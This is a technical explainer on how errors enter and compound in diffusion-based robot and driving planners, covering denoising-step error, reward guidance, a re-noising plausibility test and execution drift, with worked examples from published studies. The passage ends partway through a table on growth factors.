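# Compounding errors in diffusion-based planners: how small deviations grow over long trajectories and how to contain them

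## How a diffusion planner works and where errors enter

A diffusion planner is a machine-learning model that plans what a robot or vehicle will do by starting from random noise and gradually removing it until a usable trajectory remains. A trajectory is a sequence of future states (positions, speeds, joint angles), actions (forces, motor commands), or both. The method comes from image generation, where it turns noise into a picture. It is useful in robotics because it can represent several good ways of doing the same task. If half the demonstrations pass an object on the left and half on the right, a diffusion model tends to pick a side, while a model that predicts the average would steer into the object.

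Diffusion planners, like other learned controllers, can accumulate errors on long tasks. A robot that strays slightly from its plan arrives in a state slightly unlike those in its training data. The model's output for that state is likely to be a little worse, so the next movement starts from a worse position still. Engineers call this compounding error, and it can end in a collision even when each prediction looked good. To contain it, they first need to find where the error entered, which depends on how the planner makes a plan.

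### Planning by denoising

The design goes back to Diffuser, a planner that Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, built for simulated mazes, walking robots and a block-stacking arm. Diffuser represents a trajectory as an array with one column per time step, where a time step is one tick of the physical task:

$$\tau = (c_0,\, c_1,\, \dots,\, c_T), \qquad c_t = \begin{pmatrix} s_t \\ a_t \end{pmatrix}$$

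Here $c_t$ is the column for time step $t$, which holds the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. The network generates all the columns together instead of in time order, because in planning the next action depends on the goal as well as the current state.

Training starts from recorded trajectories. The training program takes one of them, $\tau^0$, picks a noise level $i$ between 1 and $N$ at random, and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

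$$\tau^i = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,\tau^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\;\epsilon$$

The coefficient $\bar\alpha_i$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $i$ rises, so at level $N$ almost nothing of the trajectory is left. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy array and the level, and training adjusts it to predict the noise, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{i,\epsilon,\tau^0}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

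This loss has no term that checks whether $s_{t+1}$ follows from $s_t$ and $a_t$. The network learns the physics only because every recorded trajectory obeyed it.

To make a plan and act on it, Diffuser runs the following loop:

1. Observe the current state $s$ and fill the array with pure noise, $\tau^N$.
2. For $i = N, \dots, 1$, compute from the network's noise prediction the mean $\mu$ of a slightly cleaner array, shift that mean towards higher reward, draw $\tau^{i-1}$ from a Gaussian around the result, and overwrite the first state with $s$.
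3. Execute the first action, discard the rest of the plan, and go back to step 1.

Overwriting the first state makes the plan start from the robot's actual position, which the initial noise contains no information about. In each pass the network adjusts a column using only its near neighbours, so agreement with the fixed first state spreads along the plan over many passes. Writing a goal into the last column works the same way. Janner and colleagues took the technique from inpainting, in which an image model fills in the missing part of a picture around the pixels it has.

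The shift towards reward is called guidance. A second network, $\mathcal{J}$, estimates the total reward of a noisy trajectory, and its gradient moves the mean from $\mu$ to $\mu + \alpha\Sigma^i\nabla\mathcal{J}(\mu)$, where $\Sigma^i$ is the preset covariance of the step and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Guidance can also push a plan away from obstacles if $\mathcal{J}$ penalises closeness to them. The stronger the guidance, the less the plan resembles the training data. Janner and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.1$ for Diffuser on every task except one dataset for a hopping robot, where they used $0.0001$, so a builder should expect to tune it for each task.

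As written, this loop is closed, meaning the planner receives a new observation before every action. In open-loop operation, it plans once at the start and the robot carries out the whole plan. *Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (2024) gives an algorithm for each mode. The Diffuser experiments used both, with the maze tasks run from a single plan of up to 384 time steps. A robot can also carry out several planned actions before it queries the planner again, and the number it carries out is called the execution horizon.

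Results described as "open loop" can still depend on feedback from a low-level controller. In point mazes, where a simulated ball has to reach a goal, *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* (2025) follows Diffuser in using a simple hand-written controller to steer the ball along the plan. The controller reacts to the ball's position even though the planner runs open loop, so a good score is weak evidence of what would happen if the planned actions went straight to the motors.

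### Two clocks

In this loop, the index $i$ counts denoising steps, each of which removes some noise from the entire plan without the robot acting. The index $t$ counts time steps, and the robot executes one action in each. The number of denoising steps and the number of time steps can be chosen independently. Diffuser used 20 denoising steps for walking plans of 32 time steps, and 100 for block-stacking plans of 128. Because its network is convolutional, the width of the initial noise array sets the length of the plan, so the same 20 denoising steps could also produce a plan of 256 time steps.

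Janner and colleagues distinguish a "diffusion timestep" from a "planning timestep", but many later papers shorten both to "timestep". The notation also varies. The driving system *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) uses $t$ for progress through denoising and $i$ for the points along the road, the reverse of Diffuser's notation. So "error accumulates across many timesteps" can mean that mistakes build up while the model denoises the plan, or that the robot drifts while it moves. The choice of remedy depends on which is meant.

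During denoising, the number of steps is known in advance, each step takes the previous step's output as its input, and no new information about the world arrives. An error at one step may persist, or later steps may remove it. Training uses only properly noised data, never the network's own slightly wrong intermediate results, a mismatch known as exposure bias. Any error left when $i$ reaches 0 stays in the plan. During execution, errors pass through the machine's dynamics and can continue for as long as the task lasts. New observations can correct them, and whether a small deviation shrinks or grows depends on the system and its controller. More denoising steps may improve a plan, but they can't correct for a shift in a robot arm's load.

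Denoising steps are separate from the plan's time steps, but they take real time to run, and the car keeps moving while they do. *Alpamayo-R1* reports 99 milliseconds from camera input to trajectory in road tests. At ten time steps a second, the car is about one step past the state the plan assumes by the time the plan is ready.

### Three places where error enters

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup past a post, and the gripper clears the post by 30 cm in every demonstration.

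The sampled plan may be wrong even if the arm follows it faithfully. For example, the demonstrations might imply 30 cm of clearance from a post, while the denoised plan leaves 5 cm. Sampling error is the difference between the plan the model produces and one drawn from the distribution it was trained to reproduce. A plan can also be wrong without sampling error, if someone has moved the post since the demonstrations. *P3* (2026) gives an example from a simulated maze with obstacles absent from the training data. The unguided planner reached the goal on every trial, but only 6% of runs avoided contact in a layout with two obstacles, and 2% in a layout with six. A more accurate sampler would not have helped, because the model was reproducing routes from a maze without those obstacles.

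A plan can also look right but be impossible for the arm to follow. The planned path may keep its 30 cm clearance but contain a corner that the motors are too weak to turn at that speed, so the arm cuts inside and passes at 12 cm. Diffuser can produce such plans because its loss does not check whether each column is consistent with the next. Denoising only the actions and computing the states from known physics makes every plan feasible. However, *DFLAT* (2026), which presents a planner for vehicles that cannot slide sideways, explains that good action sequences fill a shrinking share of the space of all sequences as the plan gets longer, so the planner needs more and more samples to find one. Denoising the path itself avoids this problem but does not guarantee feasibility. *DFLAT* tries to achieve both feasibility and efficiency with a different representation, and its developers knew of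 no earlier diffusion planner for such vehicles that was both feasible by construction and efficient over long horizons.

Lastly, a sound plan can go wrong in execution. The cup is heavier than the ones in the demonstrations, so the arm drifts another 2 mm off the plan towards the post at every time step. Without correction, the gap reaches 20 cm after 100 time steps, and the gripper clears the post by only 10 cm. This growing gap between the states reached and the states planned or demonstrated is called execution drift. Replanning from the new position helps only if the model produces good plans there, and it may not, because no demonstration came within 10 cm of the post.

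From the outside these failures look alike: the gripper came too close. Three measurements of the clearance tell them apart.

| Where the error entered | Clearance in the plan | Planned actions in an accurate simulator | Clearance of the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled plan is wrong | 5 cm | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| Arm cannot follow the plan | 30 cm | 12 cm | 12 cm |
| Execution departs from the plan | 30 cm | 30 cm | 10 cm |

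Real failures mix the three, and the comparison requires a simulator good enough to trust, but it takes little effort and helps avoid the wrong fix. Published maze results show how much this matters. In *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning*, a 2026 method that assembles long plans from overlapping short ones, replanning during execution raised success in the largest point maze from 60.6% to 77.6%. The paper attributes the gain to the correction of drift, which is plausible but not certain, since each replanning also gives the model another chance to sample a better route. With plain Diffuser, by contrast, *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* found that replanning brought no improvement in point mazes, where the plans themselves were failing. Replanning helps little when the new plans are also bad.

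### What predicting all time steps together achieves

Before Diffuser, most learned planners used a one-step model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. To look 100 steps ahead, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so errors carry forward into later predictions. *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (Janner, 2023) shows that a one-step model's errors on a simulated humanoid compound over 100 steps until the predicted body positions are physically implausible. Janner and colleagues claim that Diffuser avoids this problem because it learns to predict whole trajectories accurately and never feeds a predicted state back in to get the next one.

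The claim is right about the mechanism, but it does not imply that the predictions are accurate. When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser as an ordinary dynamics model inside a conventional trajectory optimiser, it did no better than random. They concluded that Diffuser's strength came from combining modelling with planning, not from better open-loop prediction. Joint generation is also not the only way to slow the growth of prediction error. The same humanoid comparison in Janner's thesis includes a transformer that predicts one element at a time, in temporal order, and its errors compounded far less than those of the one-step model.

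A running sum can also creep back in through the choice of what the array contains. Many robot models output relative actions, such as "move 3 mm left", and the position at step $i$ is then the starting position plus all the increments so far:

$$p_i = p_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} a_j$$

A constant bias of 1 mm per increment puts the gripper 5 cm off after 50 steps, even if the model generated all the increments jointly. The error grows faster when the model predicts accelerations. *Alpamayo-R1* predicts acceleration and curvature and integrates them into a path, so a constant acceleration error of 0.1 m/s² would displace the far end of a 6.4-second plan by about two metres. Errors that vary in sign partly cancel, and the model may learn to make them cancel, but a loss on the increments does not directly reward this.

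In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that their model did consistently better when it commanded positions rather than velocities. They speculated that position commands suffer less from compounding error, but also suggested a second possible cause. In *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the fact that each predicted position is a sum of increments to steer a real arm around obstacles absent from the demonstrations. If the predicted position at step 20 is too close to an obstacle, their guidance adjusts all 20 increments that led there, so the whole approach curves around the obstacle. The arm finished its task without a collision in 105 of 140 trials, compared with 8 of 140 for guidance that corrected each absolute position separately.

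Once the robot starts executing the plan, the environment determines its next state, which may differ from the one the model predicted. In open-loop execution, the robot applies action $a_t$, which the planner chose for the planned state $s_t$, in whatever state it has reached. Predicting all the time steps together does not correct this difference, so Diffuser's claim does not extend to execution drift.

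### Planners, policies and driving planners

Diffuser generates future states and actions together, whereas a diffusion policy generates only a short sequence of actions, given recent observations. Chi and colleagues left out future states to save computation, which speeds up denoising enough for real-time control. Their policy takes the latest $T_o$ observations, predicts $T_p$ actions and executes the first $T_a$ of them (the execution horizon) before it predicts again. With a planner such as Diffuser, a monitor can compare the predicted states with the states the robot reaches. A diffusion policy doesn't predict states, so one has to measure drift against the demonstrations or against positions computed from the commands.

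Current robot models mostly follow the policy pattern, often with flow matching in place of classical diffusion. In flow matching, the network predicts a velocity that carries noise towards data, and the sampler follows it in small numerical steps that correspond to denoising steps. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a general-purpose robot model that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. The model generates 50 actions in 5 denoising steps, and the robot executes 15 or 25 of them before starting the next batch. At 50 Hz, the robot moves for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds per batch, while a simple feedback controller tracks the commands without any new decision from the model. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with ten numerical steps, 50 predicted controls and at most 32 executed.

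Driving planners usually plan the car's path for the next several seconds. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* pairs a language model that reasons about the scene with a flow-matching decoder that produces 64 waypoints at 10 Hz in ten denoising steps. Its developers first tried predicting positions directly, but sensor noise in the data disturbed training. They switched to predicting acceleration and curvature, which the equations of a simple vehicle model convert into a path that such a vehicle could drive. They note that a car's low-level controllers typically smooth the trajectory they receive. The car therefore drives a slightly different path from the planned one even when nothing has gone wrong.

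Many driving planners also generate several candidate paths and choose one, so they can choose badly even when a good path is available. To distinguish selection errors from generation errors, *ExecDiffuser* (2026) copies the simulator's state at the moment of decision and drives every candidate for 8 seconds without replanning. If a rejected candidate turns out safer than the chosen one, the error is in the selection, and further training of the path generator is unlikely to fix it.

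## Checking how much error the denoising steps add

*Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (Zhou, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether predicting all the time steps together makes long predictions more accurate than predicting them one at a time.

Zhou and colleagues trained several models to predict the states of simulated walking robots from a given sequence of actions. Two were one-step models, an ordinary small network and a diffusion model. A transformer also predicted one step at a time, but took the whole history as input. The last, a multi-step diffusion model, generated many future states together. They then measured how the median position error changed with length on 1,024 recorded sequences of 256 time steps. The ordinary one-step network's error grew rapidly. The transformer did better than the one-step diffusion model, and the multi-step diffusion model had the lowest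 error on the kind of data it was trained on. It also generalised best to recordings of better and worse behaviour, especially when the actions stayed fairly close to the training data.

They also tested each model in a planner that sampled candidate action sequences, predicted the outcome of each, executed the first action of the best one and then planned again. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert, the planner averaged 57.1 with the ordinary one-step network, 57.8 with one-step diffusion, 59.8 with the transformer and 66.0 with multi-step diffusion. But when they replaced both the prediction model and the model that proposed actions with ordinary networks that output whole sequences, the score dropped to 50.0, lower than with any of the one-step models. Predicting a whole sequence at once seems to need a model expressive enough to represent whole trajectories.

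This is a better result than Janner and colleagues got when they used Diffuser as an ordinary dynamics model. One likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues' model takes the actions as given and predicts only the states, while Diffuser generates both. So joint prediction can slow the growth of error over time steps. But it adds a chain of denoising steps, in which errors can also build up.

### How an error passes from one denoising step to the next

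Because of exposure bias, an error in one denoising step is likely to make the next prediction slightly worse. Most of the analysis of this effect comes from image generation in 2023, when models often ran for hundreds of steps, so the mechanism is more likely to apply to planners than the specific numbers are.

Ning, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating the Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models*, worked out what one imperfect step does to the noise. At level $i+1$ the sampler first estimates the clean trajectory, $\hat\tau^0$. It then builds the next array from that estimate, the current array and some fresh noise:

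$$\hat\tau^{i} = A_i\,\hat\tau^0 + B_i\,\tau^{i+1} + \text{fresh noise}, \qquad A_i = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,\beta_{i+1}}{1-\bar\alpha_{i+1}}$$

Here $\beta_{i+1}$ is the noise variance that training adds between levels $i$ and $i+1$. Suppose the estimate $\hat\tau^0$ is off by a random error with standard deviation $e_{i+1}$. That error enters the new array multiplied by $A_i$, and since the variances of independent errors add, the noise in the new array has variance

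$$(1-\bar\alpha_i) + (A_i\,e_{i+1})^2$$

The first term is the variance the network was trained on at level $i$. The second term is never negative, so any prediction error makes the array noisier than it should be. Treating the error as independent Gaussian noise is a simplification, but the measurements agree with the prediction. In 20-step sampling of small images, the excess variance grew towards the end of the chain.

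Ning, Sangineto and colleagues measured the effect of chain length in an earlier experiment (*Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models*, 2023). They added noise to real images up to a chosen level, had the model denoise them, and scored the results with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they match better.

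| Denoising steps | Standard training | Training with perturbed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.983 | 0.972 |
| 300 | 1.808 | 1.594 |
| 500 | 2.587 | 2.198 |
| 700 | 3.105 | 2.539 |
| 1,000 | 3.544 | 2.742 |

The rise in the middle column doesn't by itself show that errors accumulate, because the longer chains also start from noisier images, which are harder to restore. The right-hand column is better evidence. For that model, training added extra noise to the network's input but left the prediction target unchanged, which gave the network practice with slightly wrong inputs. The change improved the score by about 1% at 100 steps and 23% at 1,000, as one would expect if errors at each step were causing further errors later in the long chains. Planners usually run 100 steps or fewer, where the benefit was smallest.

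### Adding up the errors

Suppose a planner runs 20 denoising steps and each adds an error of 0.01 to some entry of the plan. If later steps pass every earlier error on in full, the total is 0.20. If each step retains only 80% of the error it receives, the total is

$$0.01\,(1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots + 0.8^{19}) \approx 0.05$$

With 100 steps, the first total would be 1.00 and the second would still be 0.05. If each step instead enlarged the earlier error by 10%, the total would already be 0.57 after 20 steps.

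Which of these is closest depends on the network. In the update above, the weight $B_i$ on the current array is less than 1, so the error carried over directly from that array shrinks. The old error also affects the network's new estimate, which may correct it or make it worse. Errors are likely to grow where the data contain two routes, since a tiny difference between two arrays can send one left of an obstacle and the other right.

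A theorem by Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling is as easy as learning the score*, limits the total for samplers that add fresh noise at each step. It concerns the score, which is the direction in which a noisy trajectory becomes more probable. Apart from a scale factor and a sign, the score is what the network predicts when it predicts noise. Let $q$ be the distribution of the training data and $p$ the distribution of the sampler's output. Then, up to a constant factor,

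$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\gamma)}\;e^{-S} \;+\; \left(L\sqrt{dh} + L\,m\,h\right)\sqrt{S} \;+\; \varepsilon\sqrt{S}$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to any one event. If it is 0.05, sampled plans cross a wall at most 5 percentage points more often than trajectories from the training distribution do. The three terms have separate causes:

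- Sampling starts from pure noise $\gamma$, although the noised data still contain a trace of the original. The mismatch, measured by the divergence KL, fades as the total length $S$ of the noising process grows.
- The sampler moves in finite steps of size $h$. This error shrinks with smaller steps, and it is larger for plans with more entries $d$, for data of larger typical size $m$ and for a score that changes more sharply ($L$).
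- The network's score is wrong by $\varepsilon$, a root-mean-square error.

In the proof, the squared score errors of the steps, weighted by step length, add up, and the distance grows with the square root of the sum. A noising process four times as long therefore doubles the last term, and nothing in the bound grows exponentially. Like the training loss, $\varepsilon$ is measured on correctly noised data, so under the theorem's assumptions exposure bias can't turn a very small training error into a large sampling error.

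The theorem explains how step errors can combine, but its assumptions leave out too much of what a planner does to certify a particular one. It takes the network's accuracy as given, and *From Score Learning to Discretized Sampling* (2026) points out that earlier sampling guarantees do the same. Many robot policies use DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise and needs fewer steps. *O(d/T) Convergence Theory for Diffusion Probabilistic Models under Minimal Assumptions* (2024) cites a counterexample in which the same kind of score accuracy isn't enough for DDIM to converge. The bound above also fails for trajectories that obey physics exactly, because they fill only a thin surface in the space of all arrays. For that case, Chen and colleagues prove a weaker result that compares the output with a slightly blurred version of the data. The theorem doesn't cover errors in reward guidance either.

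### Whether this matters for robot actions

Robot movements are much smoother than images, so they may need far fewer denoising steps. In *Hyper-DP3*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a small diffusion policy around this idea. They split about 20,000 recorded action sequences, each 32 time steps long, into slow and fast waves. The two slowest waves accounted for 98.5% of the variation, and the slowest alone for 93.2%.

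From this they derived a bound on the relative error of few-step sampling:

$$\text{relative error} \;\le\; \frac{m}{n\,V}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha^2} \;+\; \frac{\eta}{n}$$

Here $m$ is the number of slow waves counted as signal, $n$ is the number of time steps, $V$ is the total variance of a sequence, and $\eta$ is the share of variance in the other waves. The ratio $\sigma^2/\alpha^2$ compares noise with signal before the last denoising step, and is about 1 for two-step sampling. With $m=1$, $n=32$ and $\eta=0.07$, Zhang and colleagues estimate the two-step error at about 0.25%.

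The arithmetic doesn't support that figure. The last term is given as 0.00007, but $0.07/32$ is 0.0022, which raises the bound to about 0.45%. The formula also divides the average error per time step by the total variance of all 32 steps. Using the total error instead multiplies the bound by 32, to about 14%. The real error may be much smaller than this upper bound, but the formula doesn't show that it is negligible.

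The bound also assumes that the network returns the best possible estimate, that the array is correctly noised when it reaches the last step, and that the data follow a single Gaussian. It therefore doesn't account for the trained network's own error, exposure bias or any choice between two routes, the three things a builder would most want to check.

Zhang and colleagues' tests of trained networks are better evidence. The mean squared difference between a network's two-step and 100-step outputs was 0.002 on smooth artificial trajectories scaled to unit variance, and 0.039 on trajectories with equal energy in slow and fast waves. The comparison can't detect mistakes common to both outputs, but it supports the link between smoothness and few-step sampling. Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of steps in closed-loop tests of three simulated hand tasks, with 5,000 episodes per task and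 setting. The table gives the average success rates of Hyper-DP3 and of DP3, an older policy with about a hundred times as many parameters.

| Denoising steps | Hyper-DP3 | DP3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 58.2% | 59.3% |
| 5 | 57.7% | 59.3% |
| 10 | 58.0% | 59.9% |

Using more than two denoising steps brought almost no improvement. About four episodes in ten failed at every setting, so those failures probably have another cause, such as errors in the network or drift during execution. Both policies produced short action sequences, and the result may not carry over to a plan for navigating a maze over hundreds of time steps.

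#### Clipping in the early steps

Clemente, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Two-Steps Diffusion Policy for Robotic Manipulation via Genetic Denoising* that extra steps can also do harm. They traced much of the damage to a safeguard in the standard sampler. To estimate the clean actions, the sampler subtracts the predicted noise and divides by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}$, which is close to zero at the start of sampling. If this divisor is 0.01, an error of 0.02 in the predicted noise becomes an error of 2 in the action, as wide as the permitted range from −1 to 1. The sampler therefore clips the estimate to that range, and most entries end up at −1 or 1. The next array then looks like a noisy version of actions that push every joint to its limit, which are rare in the training data.

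Across tasks and settings, more clipping was associated with lower scores. The table shows success rates over 100 trials on four simulated hand tasks. For each task, all rows use the same trained network, so only the sampling differs.

| Sampling method | Hammer | Relocate | Pen | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, standard | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 100 steps, no fresh noise | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
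| 5 steps, standard | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 2 steps, standard | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 2 steps, adjusted levels, less fresh noise | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The adjusted two-step version skips the noisiest levels, where the estimate is least reliable, and adds a fifth of the usual fresh noise. It does about as well as the best 100-step version, while the standard two-step version almost always fails. So whether two steps are enough depends on which noise levels they use.

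Cutting the fresh noise reduces the variety of the output. Ning, Li and colleagues had argued that adjusting this noise can't fix exposure bias, because the standard amount is already the least that the sampler's theory allows. Clemente and colleagues went below that minimum and accepted less variety. When they removed the noise from an image model, it produced distorted faces, but a robot needs only one good action sequence. Losing variety may matter more for a planner that has to find an unusual safe route.

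Their full method, genetic denoising, runs a group of candidate arrays in parallel. Before each step, it favours the candidates with the smallest predicted noise and replaces the rest with copies of them. With two steps, it succeeded in 91% to 100% of trials on the four hand tasks. On Robomimic, a second set of manipulation tasks, none of these choices made much difference. On the hardest task there, hanging a tool, the success rate was 53% with 100 standard steps and 55% with five. Clemente and colleagues suspect that the way the network uses its observations limits performance there, but they didn't test this.

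#### When the plan settles on a route

An early error would matter more if the first denoising steps fixed which way the plan goes round an obstacle. Some indirect evidence suggests that they do. Zhang and colleagues cite findings that diffusion models form slow waves first and add fine detail later, and the choice between left and right depends mostly on slow waves. But Clemente and colleagues suspect that with the full amount of fresh noise, a sample can still jump from one solution to another in late steps. They suggested this to explain why genetic denoising did badly with full noise, but didn't observe the jumps directly.

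A builder can test whether the early denoising steps determine a particular planner's route by stopping the denoising halfway, copying the array 50 times and finishing each copy with different noise. If all 50 plans pass an obstacle on the same side, the first half determined the route, and later steps won't correct a bad choice.

### How guidance pushes plans away from the data

Guidance changes the output of each denoising step, so it can add error even when the network is accurate. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (Lee and Choi, 2025) showed that the usual way of training the guide gives the wrong gradient.

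Suppose the goal is to sample plans with probability proportional to the model's own probability times $e^{\mathcal J}$, where $\mathcal J$ is the total reward. For a noisy array $\tau^i$, the guide should then follow the gradient of

$$\mathcal J_i(\tau^i) = \log \mathbb E\!\left[e^{\mathcal J(\tau^0)} \,\middle|\, \tau^i\right]$$

A network trained to predict reward by minimising squared error approximates the plain average instead, $\mathbb E[\mathcal J(\tau^0)\mid\tau^i]$. Lee and Choi call the size of the difference between the two gradients the guidance gap.

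Suppose a noisy array can become either a plan with reward 2, with probability $p$, or a plan with reward 0. The average reward is $2p$, so its gradient with respect to $p$ is always 2. The gradient of the correct function is 3.9 when $p$ is 0.1 and 0.95 when $p$ is 0.9. The trained guide therefore pushes too weakly when the good plan is unlikely and about twice as hard as it should when the good plan is almost certain. More training won't remove this error, because the network is learning the wrong quantity.

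Lee and Choi also proved that, for some noisy array, the gap is at least

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}}\,\sqrt d$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the plan and $c$ doesn't depend on $d$. Doubling the length of the plan doubles $d$ and raises this lower bound by about 41%. The result concerns the worst case and gives no value for $c$, so it can't predict the gap for a typical plan. It does give a reason to expect more trouble from guidance on long plans.

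Their remedy, LoMAP, pulls the array back towards the training data after each guided denoising step:

1. Estimate the clean plan from the current array.
2. Find the recorded trajectories most similar to it.
3. Add noise to those trajectories, up to the current noise level.
4. Find the main directions in which they vary, keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance.
5. Remove every part of the current array that lies outside those directions.

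LoMAP needs no extra training. In large simulated mazes, it reduced the number of plans that went through walls and raised Diffuser's score from 123.0 to 151.9. In mazes where a four-legged robot has to walk to the goal, the average score rose from 13.3 to 34.2, and on walking tasks it rose from 77.5 to 82.8.

These gains don't prove that the guidance gap caused the bad plans. In the wall-crossing test, the planner received only a start and a goal, so ordinary sampling error may have produced many of them. The projection corrects both kinds of error. It also limits the plan to combinations of recorded trajectories. If someone has moved an obstacle since the recordings, the safe detour may lie in a direction that step 5 removes. This matters for safety guidance, which has to steer around such obstacles.

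### The re-noising test

A planner can check a finished plan by partly destroying it and rebuilding it. Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, add noise to the plan, denoise the result with the same model and measure how far the restored plan is from the original. They repeat this with different noise and average the distances to get the restoration gap:

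$$G(\tau) = \mathbb E_\epsilon\,\big\lVert\, \tau - \text{denoise}(\tau + \sigma\epsilon)\,\big\rVert_2$$

If noise is added to a realistic plan and the model then removes it, the plan should be nearly unchanged, because the model has learned to restore similar trajectories. If a plan runs through a wall, the model is likely to move it closer to the trajectories it was trained on. Lee and colleagues add a large amount of noise, 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and flag a plan if the gap between the original and restored versions exceeds a threshold.

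They prove that a suitable threshold keeps both false alarms and missed detections rare. But the proof assumes that the model's score is clearly larger on bad plans than on good ones, which is close to what the test should establish. Their direct evidence comes from one large simulated maze, where plans through walls had larger restoration gaps than normal plans. The gap also predicted poor performance better than two measures borrowed from image generation. They leave applying this check to harder tasks, such as block stacking, to future work.

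The test can misjudge a plan in three ways. A good plan that passes an obstacle on the left may be restored as one that passes on the right, which produces a large gap. A plan that hits a recently moved obstacle may still produce a small gap. And if the model makes the same mistake every time, it may reproduce a faulty plan closely. Setting the threshold from recorded trajectories that the model didn't train on helps with the first problem, but the other two require a separate check against the current map or a simulator.

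Lee and colleagues also trained a network to predict the gap and used it as guidance. Diffuser's score in the large maze rose from 123.5 to 135.4, and its average in block stacking rose from 48.8 to 58.2. With a larger planning budget, the sampler exploited the predictor's errors and the results got worse, until they added a penalty that prevented this. In Lee and Choi's later maze test, this guidance left more plans going through walls than LoMAP did, and it concentrated the plans on fewer routes. A small gap is also weaker evidence of a good plan once guidance is minimising the gap, so it is safer to keep the test out of the planning loop if it is meant to judge the planner.

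### A procedure for finding the source

These checks can run before the planner goes on a robot. They need a fixed set of starting states, recorded trajectories held out from training, and a way to score plans without executing them. Useful scores are the clearance from obstacles and the mismatch between each planned state and the state an accurate simulator computes from the planned action.

1. Sample plans with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 denoising steps from the same starting noise. Record the scores, the noise levels visited and the share of entries that the sampler clips.
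2. Switch off reward guidance but keep the fixed start and goal. Compare how realistic the plans are, ignoring their reward, which will probably fall.
3. Run the re-noising test on the recorded trajectories, the unguided plans and the guided plans. Use the recorded trajectories to set the normal range.

| Result | Likely source | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Plans improve with more steps | Steps too large | More steps, or better-chosen noise levels |
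| Plans get worse with more steps | Clipping or exposure bias | Fewer steps, less fresh noise, training with perturbed inputs |
| Only the guided plans are unrealistic | Guidance | Weaker guidance, or projection towards the data |
| Unguided plans are unrealistic at every step count | Network error | More data, more training or a different model |
| Plans are realistic but hit a new obstacle | Change since training | Updated data, or guidance from a current map |
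| Plans pass every check but the robot fails | Execution | Tests of drift and feedback |

Small differences between step counts can easily be chance. With 100 trials and a success rate near 60%, the standard error of each rate is about 5 percentage points, so a 3-point gap between two settings is weak evidence that one is better. With 5,000 trials, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points. Simulated plans take little compute, so it is worth sampling thousands before choosing a setting.

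## Working out whether a small deviation will grow

If the plans pass these checks and the robot still fails, the error probably enters during execution. What happens to a deviation after it appears can then matter more than how large it was at the start. A simple model is

$$e_{t+1} = \lambda\, e_t + \varepsilon$$

Here $e_t$ is the distance between the robot and its plan at time step $t$, $\varepsilon$ is the new error that every step adds, and $\lambda$ is the factor by which one step multiplies the deviation already present. Starting from zero, the deviation after $t$ steps is

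$$e_t = \varepsilon\,(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{t-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{\lambda^t - 1}{\lambda - 1} \quad (\lambda \neq 1)$$

Denoising errors add up in the same way, but execution may last thousands of time steps. In the table, each step adds a new error of 1 mm, and the safety margin is 30 cm.

| $\lambda$ | Deviation after 100 steps | Steps until the margin is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 cm | never |
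| 1 | 10 cm | 300 |
| 1.05 | 2.6 m | 57 |

The arm that drifted 2 mm closer to the post at every step is an example of $\lambda = 1$.

When $\lambda$ is below 1, the deviation levels off at $\varepsilon/(1-\lambda)$, which may still be too high. With $\lambda = 0.99$ and 4 mm of new error per step, the limit is 40 cm, and the robot exceeds its 30 cm margin after 138 steps.

When $\lambda$ is above 1, making the model more accurate extends the safe period only a little. Halving the error to 0.5 mm doubles the safe period at $\lambda = 1$, from 300 steps to 600, but at $\lambda = 1.05$ the increase is only from 57 steps to 71. Cutting the error to 0.1 mm extends it to 103. Even if the model made no further errors, a single 1 cm deviation at $\lambda = 1.05$ would use up the margin in about 70 steps.

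### What sets the growth factor

The growth factor depends on how the system's dynamics change a deviation and how the planner responds to it. Suppose a robot should stay on a straight line, and each sideways movement $a_t$ it commands changes its distance $x_t$ from the line, so $x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t$. If the planner responds to a deviation $x$ with the movement $kx$, the growth factor is $\lambda = |1 + k|$.

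| Planner's reaction | $\lambda$ | A 1 cm deviation after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Moves back by half the deviation | 0.5 | practically zero |
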